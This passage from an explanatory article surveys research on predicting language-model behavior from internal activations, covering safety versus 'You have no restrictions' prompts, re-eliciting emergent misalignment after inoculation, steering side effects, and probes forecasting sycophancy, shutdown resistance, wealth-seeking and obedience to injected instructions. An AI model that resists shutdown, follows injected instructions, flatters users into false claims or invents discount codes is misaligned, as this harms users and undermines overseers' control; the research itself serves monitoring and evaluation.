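These averages cover the 14 smaller models, and the three largest showed the same contrast between persona and safety prompts. Results also varied widely by model, with the 20 prompts changing an average of 3.6% of layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

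Across the 17 models, those with a larger share of changed layers also tended to give answers that varied more from one system prompt to another (rank correlation 0.761). Usama and Chang measured that variation by the overlap in wording between answers, and each model contributes one point, so the result doesn't show that, within one model, a prompt that changes more layers will change sycophancy more.

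Depth also doesn't show the direction of a prompt's effect, so an evaluator who looked only at depth could not tell a prompt that forbids harmful answers from one that permits them. Safety instructions and the instruction "You have no restrictions" changed almost exactly the same layers by the same amounts, with a correlation of 0.997 between their profiles.

Usama and Chang argue that attackers get around safety prompts so easily because the prompts have a shallow effect. The evidence for this is indirect. Restoring the original activations at the most changed layers altered the output more than restoring them at the least changed layers, but they tested this on ten coding queries and measured the output by counting lines that looked like code. Even a small change can be easy to detect, since a simple classifier identified the type of system prompt from the activations at every layer, with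 an average accuracy of 97.8%. A trait direction could therefore pick up a short instruction about honesty even if the instruction barely changed most layers.

### Fine-tunes

The best evidence that a prompt-time reading can follow sampled rates comes from fine-tuned models. Inoculation prompting, a countermeasure to emergent misalignment, adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example so that the model associates the bad behavior with that prompt. Afterwards the model behaves well without the prompt, but other prompts can bring the behavior back, including some that seem unrelated to it, such as "You write secure code".

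In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would do this. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five kinds of harmful advice, then ran each model under a range of system prompts, sampling 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original malicious prompt.

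Their predictor is a relative of the projection. They recorded the activation at the last prompt token for a separate set of questions, and computed its cosine similarity to the average activation over the inoculated training examples:

score(t) = average over questions q of cos( h(q, t), μ )

Here h(q, t) is the activation for question q under system prompt t, and μ is the training average. For comparison, they measured how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt using a separate embedding model. Such a model turns a text into a vector that reflects its meaning. The table gives the rank correlations with the sampled rates. The capitalization rows come from a parallel experiment in which the suppressed habit was writing in capital letters.

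| Suppressed behavior | Model | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The comparison with text is valuable because it shows that the activations contained information a reader could not easily get from the wording of the prompts. The questions used for the reading also differed from those used to measure behavior. However, Kwon and colleagues selected the layer with the highest correlation, and their prompts ranged from open requests for bad advice to "helpful, honest, and harmless", which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The method also needs a known training context for comparison. It can help someone search for prompts that revive a behavior they deliberately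 suppressed, but it doesn't help them anticipate a behavior nobody thought of.

Comparing different fine-tunes is harder, because fine-tuning changes a model in ways that have nothing to do with the target. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models toward each of 24 traits and measured how the others changed. Many changes were common to all the training runs, and in Qwen3.5-9B they moved the model back toward its form before instruction training. The same common shift dominated the changes in activations, and training for opposite traits did not move the activations in opposite directions. So if the shop fine-tuned its assistant on past support chats and the sycophancy score rose, the rise might come from fine-tuning in general rather than from those chats. The shop could check by fine-tuning on unrelated data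 and subtracting the resulting change in score.

Hunter and colleagues also tested how well one could predict, from behavior alone, which other traits a fine-tune would shift. They gave the unmodified model a system prompt asking for the target trait and measured its other traits, which predicted the shifts with a rank correlation of 0.58. The correlation was 0.71 for predictions from running the same fine-tune on other models, and about 0.35 for forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5. An activation method for this task ought to beat the system prompt experiment, which needs no access to the model's internals.

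Activations recorded before a fine-tune contain some information about its effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations for each test question, fine-tuned the model on harmful data, and trained a regression to predict from the activations how aligned the model's answers to each question would be afterwards. The regression explained 20% to 50% of the variance in alignment across questions it had not been trained on. It helps identify which questions are likely to get misaligned answers after such a fine-tune, but not which fine-tunes are dangerous. Some of its predictive power may also come from the questions' topics.

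### Steering vectors

With a steering vector, the obvious reading is circular. If software adds α times the trait direction v to an activation, the score at that layer becomes

(a + αv) · v / ‖v‖ = s + α‖v‖

Steering raises the trait's score by α‖v‖ whether or not the answers change. It also changes the score for another trait, with direction u, by α‖v‖ cos(v, u), where cos(v, u) is the cosine similarity between the two directions. As a safety check, engineers therefore often test whether a steering vector is nearly at right angles to another direction, such as the one for refusing harmful requests.

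The check predicts side effects poorly. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the side effects they measured, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so the shop could not assume that a "friendliness" vector with low similarity to that direction would leave the assistant's refusals unchanged.

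Cosine similarity fails partly because it is symmetric, while the side effect of steering one behavior on another often depends on which of the two is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, and no symmetric measure can predict both effects in such a pair correctly.

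Ong and colleagues do better by treating the behavior being steered and the behavior being affected differently. They collect between about 1,300 and 2,000 ordinary answers and have a judge score them for every behavior. From these they train a linear probe r for each behavior at a later layer, and fit a linear map W that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering happens. The forecast side effect is

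(Wv) · r

which carries the steering vector forward through the model before comparing it with anything. For the tenth of side effects forecast to be largest, this gave the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the model and the test, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity.

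Those correlations are still low. Repeating the measurement on different prompts gives correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, so measurement noise is not the main reason. The forecasts also predict the direction of an effect better than its size. An evaluator who knew how much each behavior tends to change under other steering vectors would identify the largest effects better than the forecasts do. Evaluators could reasonably use the forecasts to choose which behaviors to test by sampling before release, since full measurement took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

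### A forecast of votes, not of the model

*Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) compares activations with outputs for election forecasting. The researchers gave seven models descriptions of imaginary voters, including attributes such as age, education and political orientation. They trained probes on political parties' published positions to locate components inside each model associated with each party. They then measured how strongly each voter description activated those components, and averaged the results over a sample of voters matched to the electorate. For six national elections, they compared both these estimates and the model's next-token probabilities with surveys of real voters.

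The activation estimates were often closer to the surveys, especially for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain, though the advantage varied by country and attribute. But the study was estimating how people vote. A forecast of the model's behavior should match the model's own output probabilities, so any difference between them and the activation estimate would be an error. The study is evidence that activations can hold information that doesn't reach the outputs. For the shop, this is more a reason for caution than encouragement, since an assistant's activations might reflect a tendency that its answers rarely show.

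### A ranking score

A projection is a length in activation space. It has no upper limit, its scale differs from trait to trait, and the formula doesn't relate its value to a share of answers. Karny and colleagues divide their scores by the largest ones they could obtain from deliberately extreme prompts, and their interface displays the result as a percentage. A sycophancy score of 30% therefore means 30% of the largest score obtained, not that three answers in ten will be sycophantic.

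At best, the shop can use projections to rank configurations, and even the ranking can be wrong when it averages scores over messages. Suppose the true rate of endorsing false claims is 2% at a score of 0, 10% at a score of 1 and 60% at a score of 2. A system prompt that scores 1 on every message has a rate of 10%. Another that scores 0 on half the messages and 2 on the other half has the same average score but a rate of 31%. To avoid this error, the shop would have to convert each score to a rate before averaging, which requires the curve relating scores to rates.

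Decoding settings such as temperature are a further obstacle because they act after the model has computed its activations. A prompt-time projection is identical at temperature 0.2 and temperature 1, but the rate may be quite different. A curve from scores to rates therefore holds only for the settings used to sample the answers it was fitted to. Once the shop has those answers, it can also use them to choose the direction by training a supervised probe.

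## Training a probe to predict the rate of a chosen behavior

The kitchen shop can train a supervised probe to predict how often a customer message will lead to a chosen behavior. It repeatedly samples its assistant's answers to several hundred messages, counts how often each message leads to the behavior, and fits a small model that predicts those rates from the activations. The probe then needs only one prefill to make a forecast for a new message, and it gives a probability instead of a trait score.

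### The procedure

1. Collect prompts from the expected use, and sample K rollouts for each one under the configuration of interest.
2. Judge the rollouts. The label for a prompt is the share of its rollouts that show the behavior.
3. Run each prompt through the model and store the activations at several layers and at the last few prompt tokens.
4. Divide the prompts into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
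5. For each combination of layer, token position and regularization strength, fit a linear model on the training set. Keep the combination that predicts best on the validation set.
6. Forecast the rates for the test prompts once, and compare them with the sampled rates.

The shop might use 600 messages that contain a false claim, with ten rollouts each, which makes 6,000 answers to judge.

For an activation a, a logistic probe forecasts the rate

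p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The formula turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If kᵢ of the K rollouts for prompt i show the behavior, fitting means finding the w and b that minimize

−Σᵢ [ kᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (K − kᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum measures how improbable the observed counts would be if the forecasts were true. A message with 3 hits in 10 rollouts adds 6.1 to the sum if the forecast is 0.30, 6.9 if it is 0.50 and 9.3 if it is 0.05. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) uses this kind of loss to train a probe that predicts success rates. One variant also estimates how reliable each forecast is.

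Ridge regression is a simpler alternative that minimizes squared errors plus the same penalty on the weights. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, use it to predict how often a model will solve a problem. Ridge regression can produce forecasts below 0 or above 1, which is a problem if the shop wants probabilities but not if it only wants to rank prompts.

### Reasons for each choice

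Labeling each prompt with the share of rollouts that show the behavior preserves differences that a single answer would hide. Under greedy decoding, a message with a rate of 0.30 and one with a rate of 0.02 will often both get an answer without the behavior, so a probe trained on those answers can't learn to tell the two apart. Dong and colleagues, who used greedy answers, suggest averaging over about ten samples for a model that will run with random sampling. Labels from a few rollouts are noisy but unbiased, so a probe can still learn from them if there are many prompts. The test set needs more rollouts per prompt, because noisy test labels make even a perfect forecast look inaccurate.

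All rollouts and paraphrases of one message belong in the same set. Otherwise the probe can do well on the test set by memorizing messages from the training set.

The best layer to probe depends on what is being predicted. Dong and colleagues could predict whether an answer would be correct about equally well from all but the earliest layers, but they predicted an answer's length best from the middle layers and which animal would appear in a story best from the later ones. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the assistant's turn begins. Lugoloobi and colleagues search over these tokens for the best one to probe, because it differed between models and datasets.

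Searching over many probes makes separate validation data necessary. With 24 layers, four positions and eight regularization strengths, there are 768 candidate probes, and the best score on any dataset will be partly due to luck. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) keeps this luck out of its reported result when predicting whether Qwen3-4B will solve each of 444 programming tasks. The study sets aside a random fifth of the tasks, chooses the layer and regularization strength by cross-validation within the rest, refits the probe, and scores it once on the held-out fifth. It repeats this procedure for 50 random splits. The best layer varied across splits, and the layer chosen most often was selected in only 16 of them.

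The average AUROC was 0.881. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Forecasting from prompt length alone gave 0.657. For comparison, one of the probes from Lugoloobi and colleagues scored 0.757 on its 160 validation questions and 0.691 on 2,975 test questions.

Regularization is important because the probe has 4,096 weights but only 400 training prompts. Without it, a linear model can usually fit any labels exactly, even random ones. The penalty λ‖w‖² discourages the large weights that such a fit tends to require.

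More flexible probes improve predictions only slightly. Kortukov and colleagues gained only a few points of accuracy from a small neural network. Dong and colleagues used small networks throughout, and their results for predicting correctness stopped improving at about eight hidden units.

### Forecasts from partway through an answer

Kortukov and colleagues applied rate probes to behaviors rather than to success at a task. They studied four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. They used multiple-choice questions to measure three behaviors: choosing a smaller immediate reward, seeking wealth and resisting shutdown. They used free-form answers to measure three more: complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction injected into the user's text, and siding with someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong.

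For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and split each answer into sentences. From the end of every sentence they sampled ten continuations (30 for the DeepSeek model). They labeled each of these points with the share of continuations that showed the behavior. They then trained a logistic probe to predict this label from the activations of one middle layer at the same point, using 100 prompts per behavior for training and 100 others for testing.

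Forecasts were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for the free-form behaviors and by 20 to 30 points for the multiple-choice ones. They were on the correct side of 50% in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behavior, and in more than 70% of cases for 20 of the 24 combinations. With errors of this size, the shop could still pick out messages with a rate of 0.60, but it could not tell a rate of 0.05 from one of 0.10.

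Both measures can make forecasts of an uncommon behavior look better than they are. Without steering, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its answers. Always forecasting 0 would therefore give an average error of about 8 points and would be on the correct side of 50% for at least 84% of prompts. The probes had clearly lower errors than random guesses and than a constant forecast of the average rate, but the average is a weak baseline when most rates are near 0. In the wealth-seeking case, its average error could be as high as 14 points. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) uses the median, a stricter baseline, because no other constant has a lower mean absolute error.

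Using the probes to control answers provides more convincing evidence. Kortukov and colleagues had each model write ten candidates for the next sentence and kept the one with the lowest forecast, repeating this until the answer was complete. The DeepSeek model's choice of immediate rewards fell from 46.2% to 5.1%. The effect was much smaller in some other cases. For Qwen3-14B on injected instructions, the rate fell only from 79.3% to 72.7%. All ten candidates continued the same prompt, so the probe could not have ranked them by the prompt's topic. The rankings must have reflected something about where each answer was heading, although the candidates' wording may have revealed much of that.

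The earliest reading comes after the first sentence of reasoning, so none of these results is a forecast from the prompt alone. The averages also include readings from late in the reasoning and from the final answer, when the outcome is often already clear. A reading at the prompt would probably be less accurate.

### Detecting a behavior and predicting it

Kortukov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in activations. Detection features reflect a behavior already present in the text, and prediction features reflect how likely it is to appear later. To compare them, they trained a second probe of the same type only on activations from final answers, where the behavior had either occurred or not, and used it to forecast the outcome from earlier sentences.

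This detector made worse forecasts than the original probe for every behavior. The gap narrowed toward the last third of the reasoning and nearly disappeared in the final answer.

The shop example suggests why. Suppose a detector learns from finished answers, some telling customers they are right about the 60 days and others correcting them. The easiest difference to learn is the agreement itself. When a new message arrives, the assistant has not yet agreed or disagreed, so that difference is missing whether the rate of agreement will be 0.05 or 0.60. The detector's output then depends on incidental details, such as how agreeable the customer's wording is. A predictor trained at the end of the prompt can use whatever information is available there, such as the customer's insistence or the instruction to keep customers happy.

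Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behavior differently. Their results could also arise because activations in a final answer differ in many ways from those in the reasoning, so a probe trained on one kind of text may fail on the other. Either way, the shop should train its probe at the position where it intends to read activations.

The result also casts doubt on trait directions. Karny and colleagues built theirs from answer tokens, which makes them detectors in this sense, and a detector's score before the model answers may predict the answer poorly.

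### Forecasts from the prompt alone

The difference between two average activations can serve as a predictor if both averages are taken from the prompt. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of each question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then subtracted the average for questions the model answered wrongly from the average for those it answered correctly, judging each question by a single answer generated at temperature 0.

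On trivia questions, the resulting direction predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83. For five of the six models, a classifier that saw only an embedding of the question's text scored about five points higher. The probes trained on trivia did better than the text classifier on new subjects, such as questions about which country a city is in, where they reached 0.73 to 0.88 and the text classifier reached 0.66 to 0.71. About 160 training questions gave a reasonably good direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

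Neither method transferred from trivia to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where the activations scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K itself, and these scored higher, at 0.66 to 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B and two math models, although these are not the same models as in the trivia test. The activations therefore probably contained the information, but the trivia direction didn't capture it. Likewise, a probe that the shop trains on messages about returns is likely to be less reliable for messages about warranties.

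One task in the study by Dong and colleagues resembles the blender case. They asked models to discuss a statement and then agree or disagree with it, and used probes to predict from the prompt whether the model's stance would match the truth. The probes beat chance, including on a second dataset they were not trained on. The researchers tested the effect of model size only for answer length and the choice of animal, where larger models within a family gave better results.

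Answer length is a useful test because measuring it doesn't require a judge. Merzouk and colleagues trained linear probes to predict it from activations at the last prompt token in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On ordinary datasets, the probes' errors were 12% to 43% smaller than those from always predicting the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the probe's average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the median and 51 for a model that used the prompt's length and words. The lengths of repeated answers to the same prompt typically differed from their median by 30 to 35 tokens, so even a perfect forecast made before the answer began could not have removed most of the error.

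The researchers left out answers that reached a limit of 1,024 tokens, about a third of those on their longest dataset. The results therefore don't show whether a probe can predict unusually long answers.

Reading the model's activations as it writes can correct an early forecast. Merzouk and colleagues compared a probe that read every token of the answer with one that read only the prompt and then counted down. Reading every token reduced the forecast error by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. In Qwen3-4B, the forecast of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often begins a correction. This increase doesn't prove that the activations contain a revised plan, because the probe may have learned only that "Wait" precedes long passages.

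### Forecasting success as reasoning gets longer

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested prompt-time forecasts on GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons before answering. They used problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students, and estimated the model's success rate on each problem from five rollouts. They trained on 640 problems, used 160 for validation and tested on 2,975. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and sampled success rates. The word-frequency model uses TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are common in one question but rare in others.

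| Predictor | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the prompt | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Word frequencies | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Question length | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Activations predicted success rates better than both text baselines at every setting, but all three predictors got worse as the model reasoned for longer. Because the text baselines also got worse, changes in the activations can't explain the whole decline, and at least part of it must come from the success rates themselves becoming harder to predict with any of these methods.

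The researchers also predicted whether the most common of five answers would be correct. The average AUROC over three other math datasets fell sharply, from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high reasoning, but the results for each dataset give a different impression.

| Dataset | Test questions | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
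| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Most of the fall comes from AIME 2025, another mathematics competition. At high reasoning, the model answered 28 of the 30 questions correctly (93.3%), so the probe's score of 0.375 depends entirely on where it ranked the two that the model missed. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77, and on MATH, the largest set, the score does not fall.

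The same two questions explain why a small neural network seemed to do better than the linear probe at high reasoning, with an average score of 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still present but no longer linear. However, the network did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K, and its average was higher only because it scored 0.858 on AIME.

The decline on the AMC problems is better established because the test set contained thousands of questions. The AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.735 and then to 0.691, and the rank correlation also fell.

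### Why more reasoning may weaken a prompt-time forecast

Noisy labels could partly explain the fall in rank correlation. Majority-vote accuracy on the AMC problems rose from 60% at low reasoning to 84% at high reasoning, which means many success rates must have moved closer to 1 and to one another. Five rollouts are too few to distinguish rates that are so similar.

Suppose longer reasoning raises a model's success rates on two problems from 0.40 and 0.80 to 0.90 and 0.98. At the original rates, five rollouts per problem would rank the two problems correctly 86% of the time. At the new rates, five rollouts would rank them correctly only 38% of the time, tie them 56% of the time, and reverse them otherwise. Even a perfect forecast would then correlate poorly with the sampled rates. With 50 rollouts per problem at the new rates, the ranking would be correct 94% of the time.

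Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 rollouts for their smaller Qwen models, where the rank correlation was 0.64. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.40 for GPT-OSS-20B, because both the model and the label noise differ. Sampling 50 answers at all three reasoning settings would show how much of the decline remains with less label noise.

A comparison in the same study also suggests that the activations kept general information about difficulty. Besides success rates, the researchers predicted how hard students had found each AMC problem, a measure that comes from many students' results and doesn't depend on the model's reasoning setting. The correlation was 0.84 for low reasoning and 0.83 for the other two settings.

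The researchers' explanation is that, with more reasoning, the model solves many problems that students find hard, so how hard a problem looks becomes less useful for predicting failure. They also found that the model writes longer reasoning for problems that students find hard, even when it can solve them reliably. The decline of the text baselines fits this explanation, since wording and length are also clues to how hard a problem looks.

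There is also a more basic reason to expect some loss. The state at the end of the prompt determines the success rate, but computing that rate may require much of the reasoning that the model has not yet done. If a solution depends on finding the right substitution on the third page, a linear probe on one token's activation is unlikely to predict whether the model will find it. This limitation is greatest for problems that require a long calculation.

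Other decisions may be predictable despite long reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool such as a search function. They tested each model on two benchmarks. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four cases and above 0.95 in three. More than 80% of the time, the decision predicted at that point matched the one a probe predicted at the end of the reasoning.

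Adding the tool-calling direction to the activations also changed the models' decisions, in up to 79% of cases at the strongest setting. Adding a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of them, so the tool-calling direction seems to have some causal role.

Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The token the probe read at that point probably contained less of the earlier information, which the model can't have lost because it keeps the stored results for the whole prompt. Dong and colleagues saw a similar dip in the middle of answers, but they reused their earlier probes at the new positions, which may explain part of it.

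The prompt lists the available tools and contains the request, so it largely settles whether to call a tool. This may be why the forecast works so well, but it leaves open whether the probe detects a decision or only how well the request fits the tools. The shop's case is probably closer to tool calling than to competition mathematics, because the customer's claim and the 30-day rule are both in the prompt. A sycophancy forecast may still be less accurate, because tool calling has a right answer that the model is usually inclined to give, while an angry customer and an instruction to please her give the model reasons to depart from the written policy.

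## Forecasting the answer as a whole, for behaviors not chosen in advance

A probe forecasts only the behavior in its training labels. Suppose the kitchen shop has trained one to forecast how often its assistant endorses false claims, and then hears that the assistant has been inventing discount codes. The probe can't forecast how often that happens, but a judge can reread the 6,000 answers that the shop sampled to train the probe and count invented codes, or instances of any other behavior that someone thinks of later.

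Two kinds of activation method are meant to let evaluators check for behaviors they didn't choose in advance. One forecasts the activations of the whole answer, so an evaluator can apply any detector to the forecast. The other trains a language model to answer written questions about activations.

### Forecasting the answer's average activation

He and Jiralerspong average the activations at one layer over the T tokens of an answer:

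A = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) / T

In Qwen3.5-9B, averaging over tokens turns an answer of any length into a single vector of 4,096 numbers. Different rollouts from one prompt give different vectors, and the aim is to forecast either the mean of these vectors or their whole distribution. Averaging over tokens preserves properties that run through an answer, such as its tone, better than brief ones. An invented code that takes up 10 tokens of a 500-token answer contributes only 2% of the average.

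*Affine anticipation* (Jiralerspong, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) presented an earlier, simpler version. He and Jiralerspong describe it as predicting the averaged activation from the last prompt token, using 500,000 prompts with one sampled answer each. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant, and according to the paper's title, answer representations are "largely linearly predictable from context". But with one answer per prompt, it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from a poor forecast and how much from random variation between answers.

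He and Jiralerspong therefore sampled four answers per prompt at temperature 1, again for 500,000 prompts. The prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained four predictors, which they call context-answer metamodels:

- The linear predictor computes Wh + b from the activation h of the last prompt token, where W is a matrix and b a vector. It is a ridge regression with 4,096 outputs instead of one.
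- The MLP, a small neural network, also forecasts the mean. It divides the prompt into 32 consecutive parts, averages the activations in each, and combines the averages using learned weights.
- The Gaussian predictor puts a bell-shaped cloud around the MLP's forecast. Differences between answers to the same prompt determine the cloud's shape, and its size can vary with the prompt.
- The flow predictor starts from random noise and moves it in 32 small steps to a plausible answer activation. Each new draw of noise gives another sample, much as each rollout gives another answer.

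### How close the forecasts come

He and Jiralerspong score forecasts of the mean with R², the share of the variation between prompts that the forecasts explain. If Āᵢ is the average over the sampled answers to prompt i, μ̂ᵢ the forecast, and Ā the average over all prompts, then

R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖μ̂ᵢ − Āᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖Āᵢ − Ā‖²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always forecasting the overall average scores 0.

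The table includes two sets of prompts that differ from the training data, WeirdChat and IFEval. WeirdChat catalogs unexpected model behaviors and the prompts that produce them, and IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions.

| Predictor | Part of the prompt used | LMSYS | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| MLP | Last token | 0.842 | 0.664 | 0.538 |
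| MLP | 32 averages | 0.874 | 0.731 | 0.684 |
| MLP | Every token | 0.881 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| Flow | 32 averages | 0.852 | 0.729 | 0.671 |

Reading the whole prompt helps the MLP most on unfamiliar prompts. It adds 0.04 on LMSYS and 0.18 on IFEval compared with reading the last token alone. The linear predictor does best with the last token, so the usual practice of placing linear probes there looks reasonable, though it misses information that a neural network can use.

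The neural networks also needed many training prompts to overtake the linear predictor, which was the best of the three when prompts were few. Sampling more answers per prompt helped less than adding prompts. With 100,000 training prompts, going from 4 to 16 answers per prompt raised the MLP's R² only from 0.860 to 0.870.

High scores are possible even if a forecast captures only the obvious differences between answers, such as subject, language and format, because these account for most of the variation between prompts. He and Jiralerspong also checked how often the real average closest to a forecast belonged to the right prompt. For the MLP's forecasts, it did 95% of the time among 541 IFEval prompts, but only 53% of the time among 2,660 WeirdChat prompts, even though R² was higher on WeirdChat. R² is therefore a poor guide to whether forecasts can distinguish prompts as similar as the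 shop's calm and angry blender messages.

### How much the answers vary

An exact forecast of the mean activation can still give the wrong rate. Suppose a linear detector gives log-odds of +4 to answers that endorse the 60-day claim and −4 to answers that correct it, and 30% of answers endorse it. The mean activation then has log-odds of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 17%. Averaging the detector's probabilities over the individual answers gives 31%, close to the true rate. Forecasting a distribution avoids this error because an evaluator can draw samples from it and average the detector's probabilities over them.

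He and Jiralerspong score these distributions with the energy score. If X and X′ are independent samples from the forecast and Y is a real answer's activation, the score is

E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

and lower is better. For a one-dimensional example, suppose half the answers to a prompt have the value 0 and half have the value 1. A forecast of exactly 0.5 is always off by 0.5 and scores 0.5. A forecast that gives 0 and 1 equal chances is also off by 0.5 on average, but its own samples differ by 0.5 on average, so it scores 0.25. The measure therefore rewards a forecast for having the right spread as well as the right center. By this measure, the Gaussian and the flow were within about 3% of each other on every test set.

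The variance ratio, which divides the forecast variance within a prompt by the observed variance, reveals a larger problem. It should be 1.

| Test set | Variance ratio, Gaussian | Variance ratio, flow | Rank correlation, Gaussian | Rank correlation, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1.53 | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| WeirdChat | 1.96 | 1.86 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| IFEval | 1.55 | 1.83 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

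The rank correlations between forecast and observed variance across prompts are fairly high, so the predictors can identify which prompts lead to varied answers, but they overestimate the variation by a factor of 1.3 to 2.

To see how this could affect a rate, suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve and the behavior occurs when the score is above a threshold. If the true rate is 10% and the forecast has the right center but 1.5 to 2 times the variance, the forecast rate will be 15% to 18%. A true rate of 1 in 1,000 would become about 6 to 14 in 1,000. The error for a particular behavior could be smaller or larger, because the variance ratio compares totals over all 4,096 dimensions and a linear detector uses only one direction.

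### Applying a detector to the forecast

With a metamodel, the shop could check some stored answers for invented codes, train a detector on those answers' activations, and apply the detector to the metamodel's forecast for each new message. The shop would not need to change the metamodel. Kortukov and colleagues found that detectors trained on finished answers make poor forecasts from earlier text. This approach offers a way around that problem because the detector receives an estimate of a finished answer.

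He and Jiralerspong tested this on 532 held-out WeirdChat prompts, with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. They compared the forecasts with those of predictors trained directly on the prompt's activations. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of flagged answers that show the behavior) over thresholds from strict to lenient.

On this measure, the MLP forecast beat the direct predictor in all four groups of behaviors: self-harm or eating disorders, deception or false claims of capability, safety failures, and any of the target behaviors. Some of the gains were small. On AUROC, at least one of the four forecasts beat the direct predictor in every group, but a different one did best in each, and choosing the best forecast after seeing the results overstates the method's performance. Averaging over a forecast distribution did not consistently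 improve on the MLP's mean, perhaps because the distributions were too wide.

It may seem odd that the forecasts helped at all, since they come from the same prompt activations and cannot contain any extra information. With the linear predictor, applying a linear detector with weights w gives

w · (Wh + b) = (Wᵀw) · h + w · b

which is just another linear probe on the last prompt token. The gain must come from training. The direct predictor had 1,596 labeled prompts to learn from, while the metamodel had also learned from half a million unlabeled prompts how features of a prompt relate to features of the answer. If so, the method should help most when labels are scarce.

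However, this experiment did not test unforeseen behaviors. He and Jiralerspong trained new metamodels for it on LMSYS and the WeirdChat training prompts, weighted equally, so the metamodels had learned from many answers of the kind they would later forecast. The shop's invented codes might hardly appear in a metamodel's training data, and its forecasts could then miss them.

A metamodel applies only to the decoding settings and chat format of its training answers, so changing the temperature would require new rollouts. A new system prompt changes the prompt's activations, so the metamodel could in principle account for it, but He and Jiralerspong did not compare system prompts.

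### Forecasting from another model's activations

He and Jiralerspong also used activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, to forecast the answer activations of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. The table gives R² for predictors trained on 100,000 prompts.

| Model writing the answers | Predictor | Using Qwen2.5's activations | Using the model's own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Linear | 0.731 | 0.785 |
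| Qwen3.5-9B | MLP | 0.806 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Linear | 0.752 | 0.771 |
| Gemma 4 12B | MLP | 0.819 | 0.846 |

The MLP loses surprisingly little accuracy with Gemma 4, even though Gemma 4 comes from a different company and divides text into different tokens. Qwen2.5 has no access to the other models' states, but its activations represent the prompt well, and this seems to be enough for most of the forecast. For example, nearly any competent model will write French verse when asked for a French poem.

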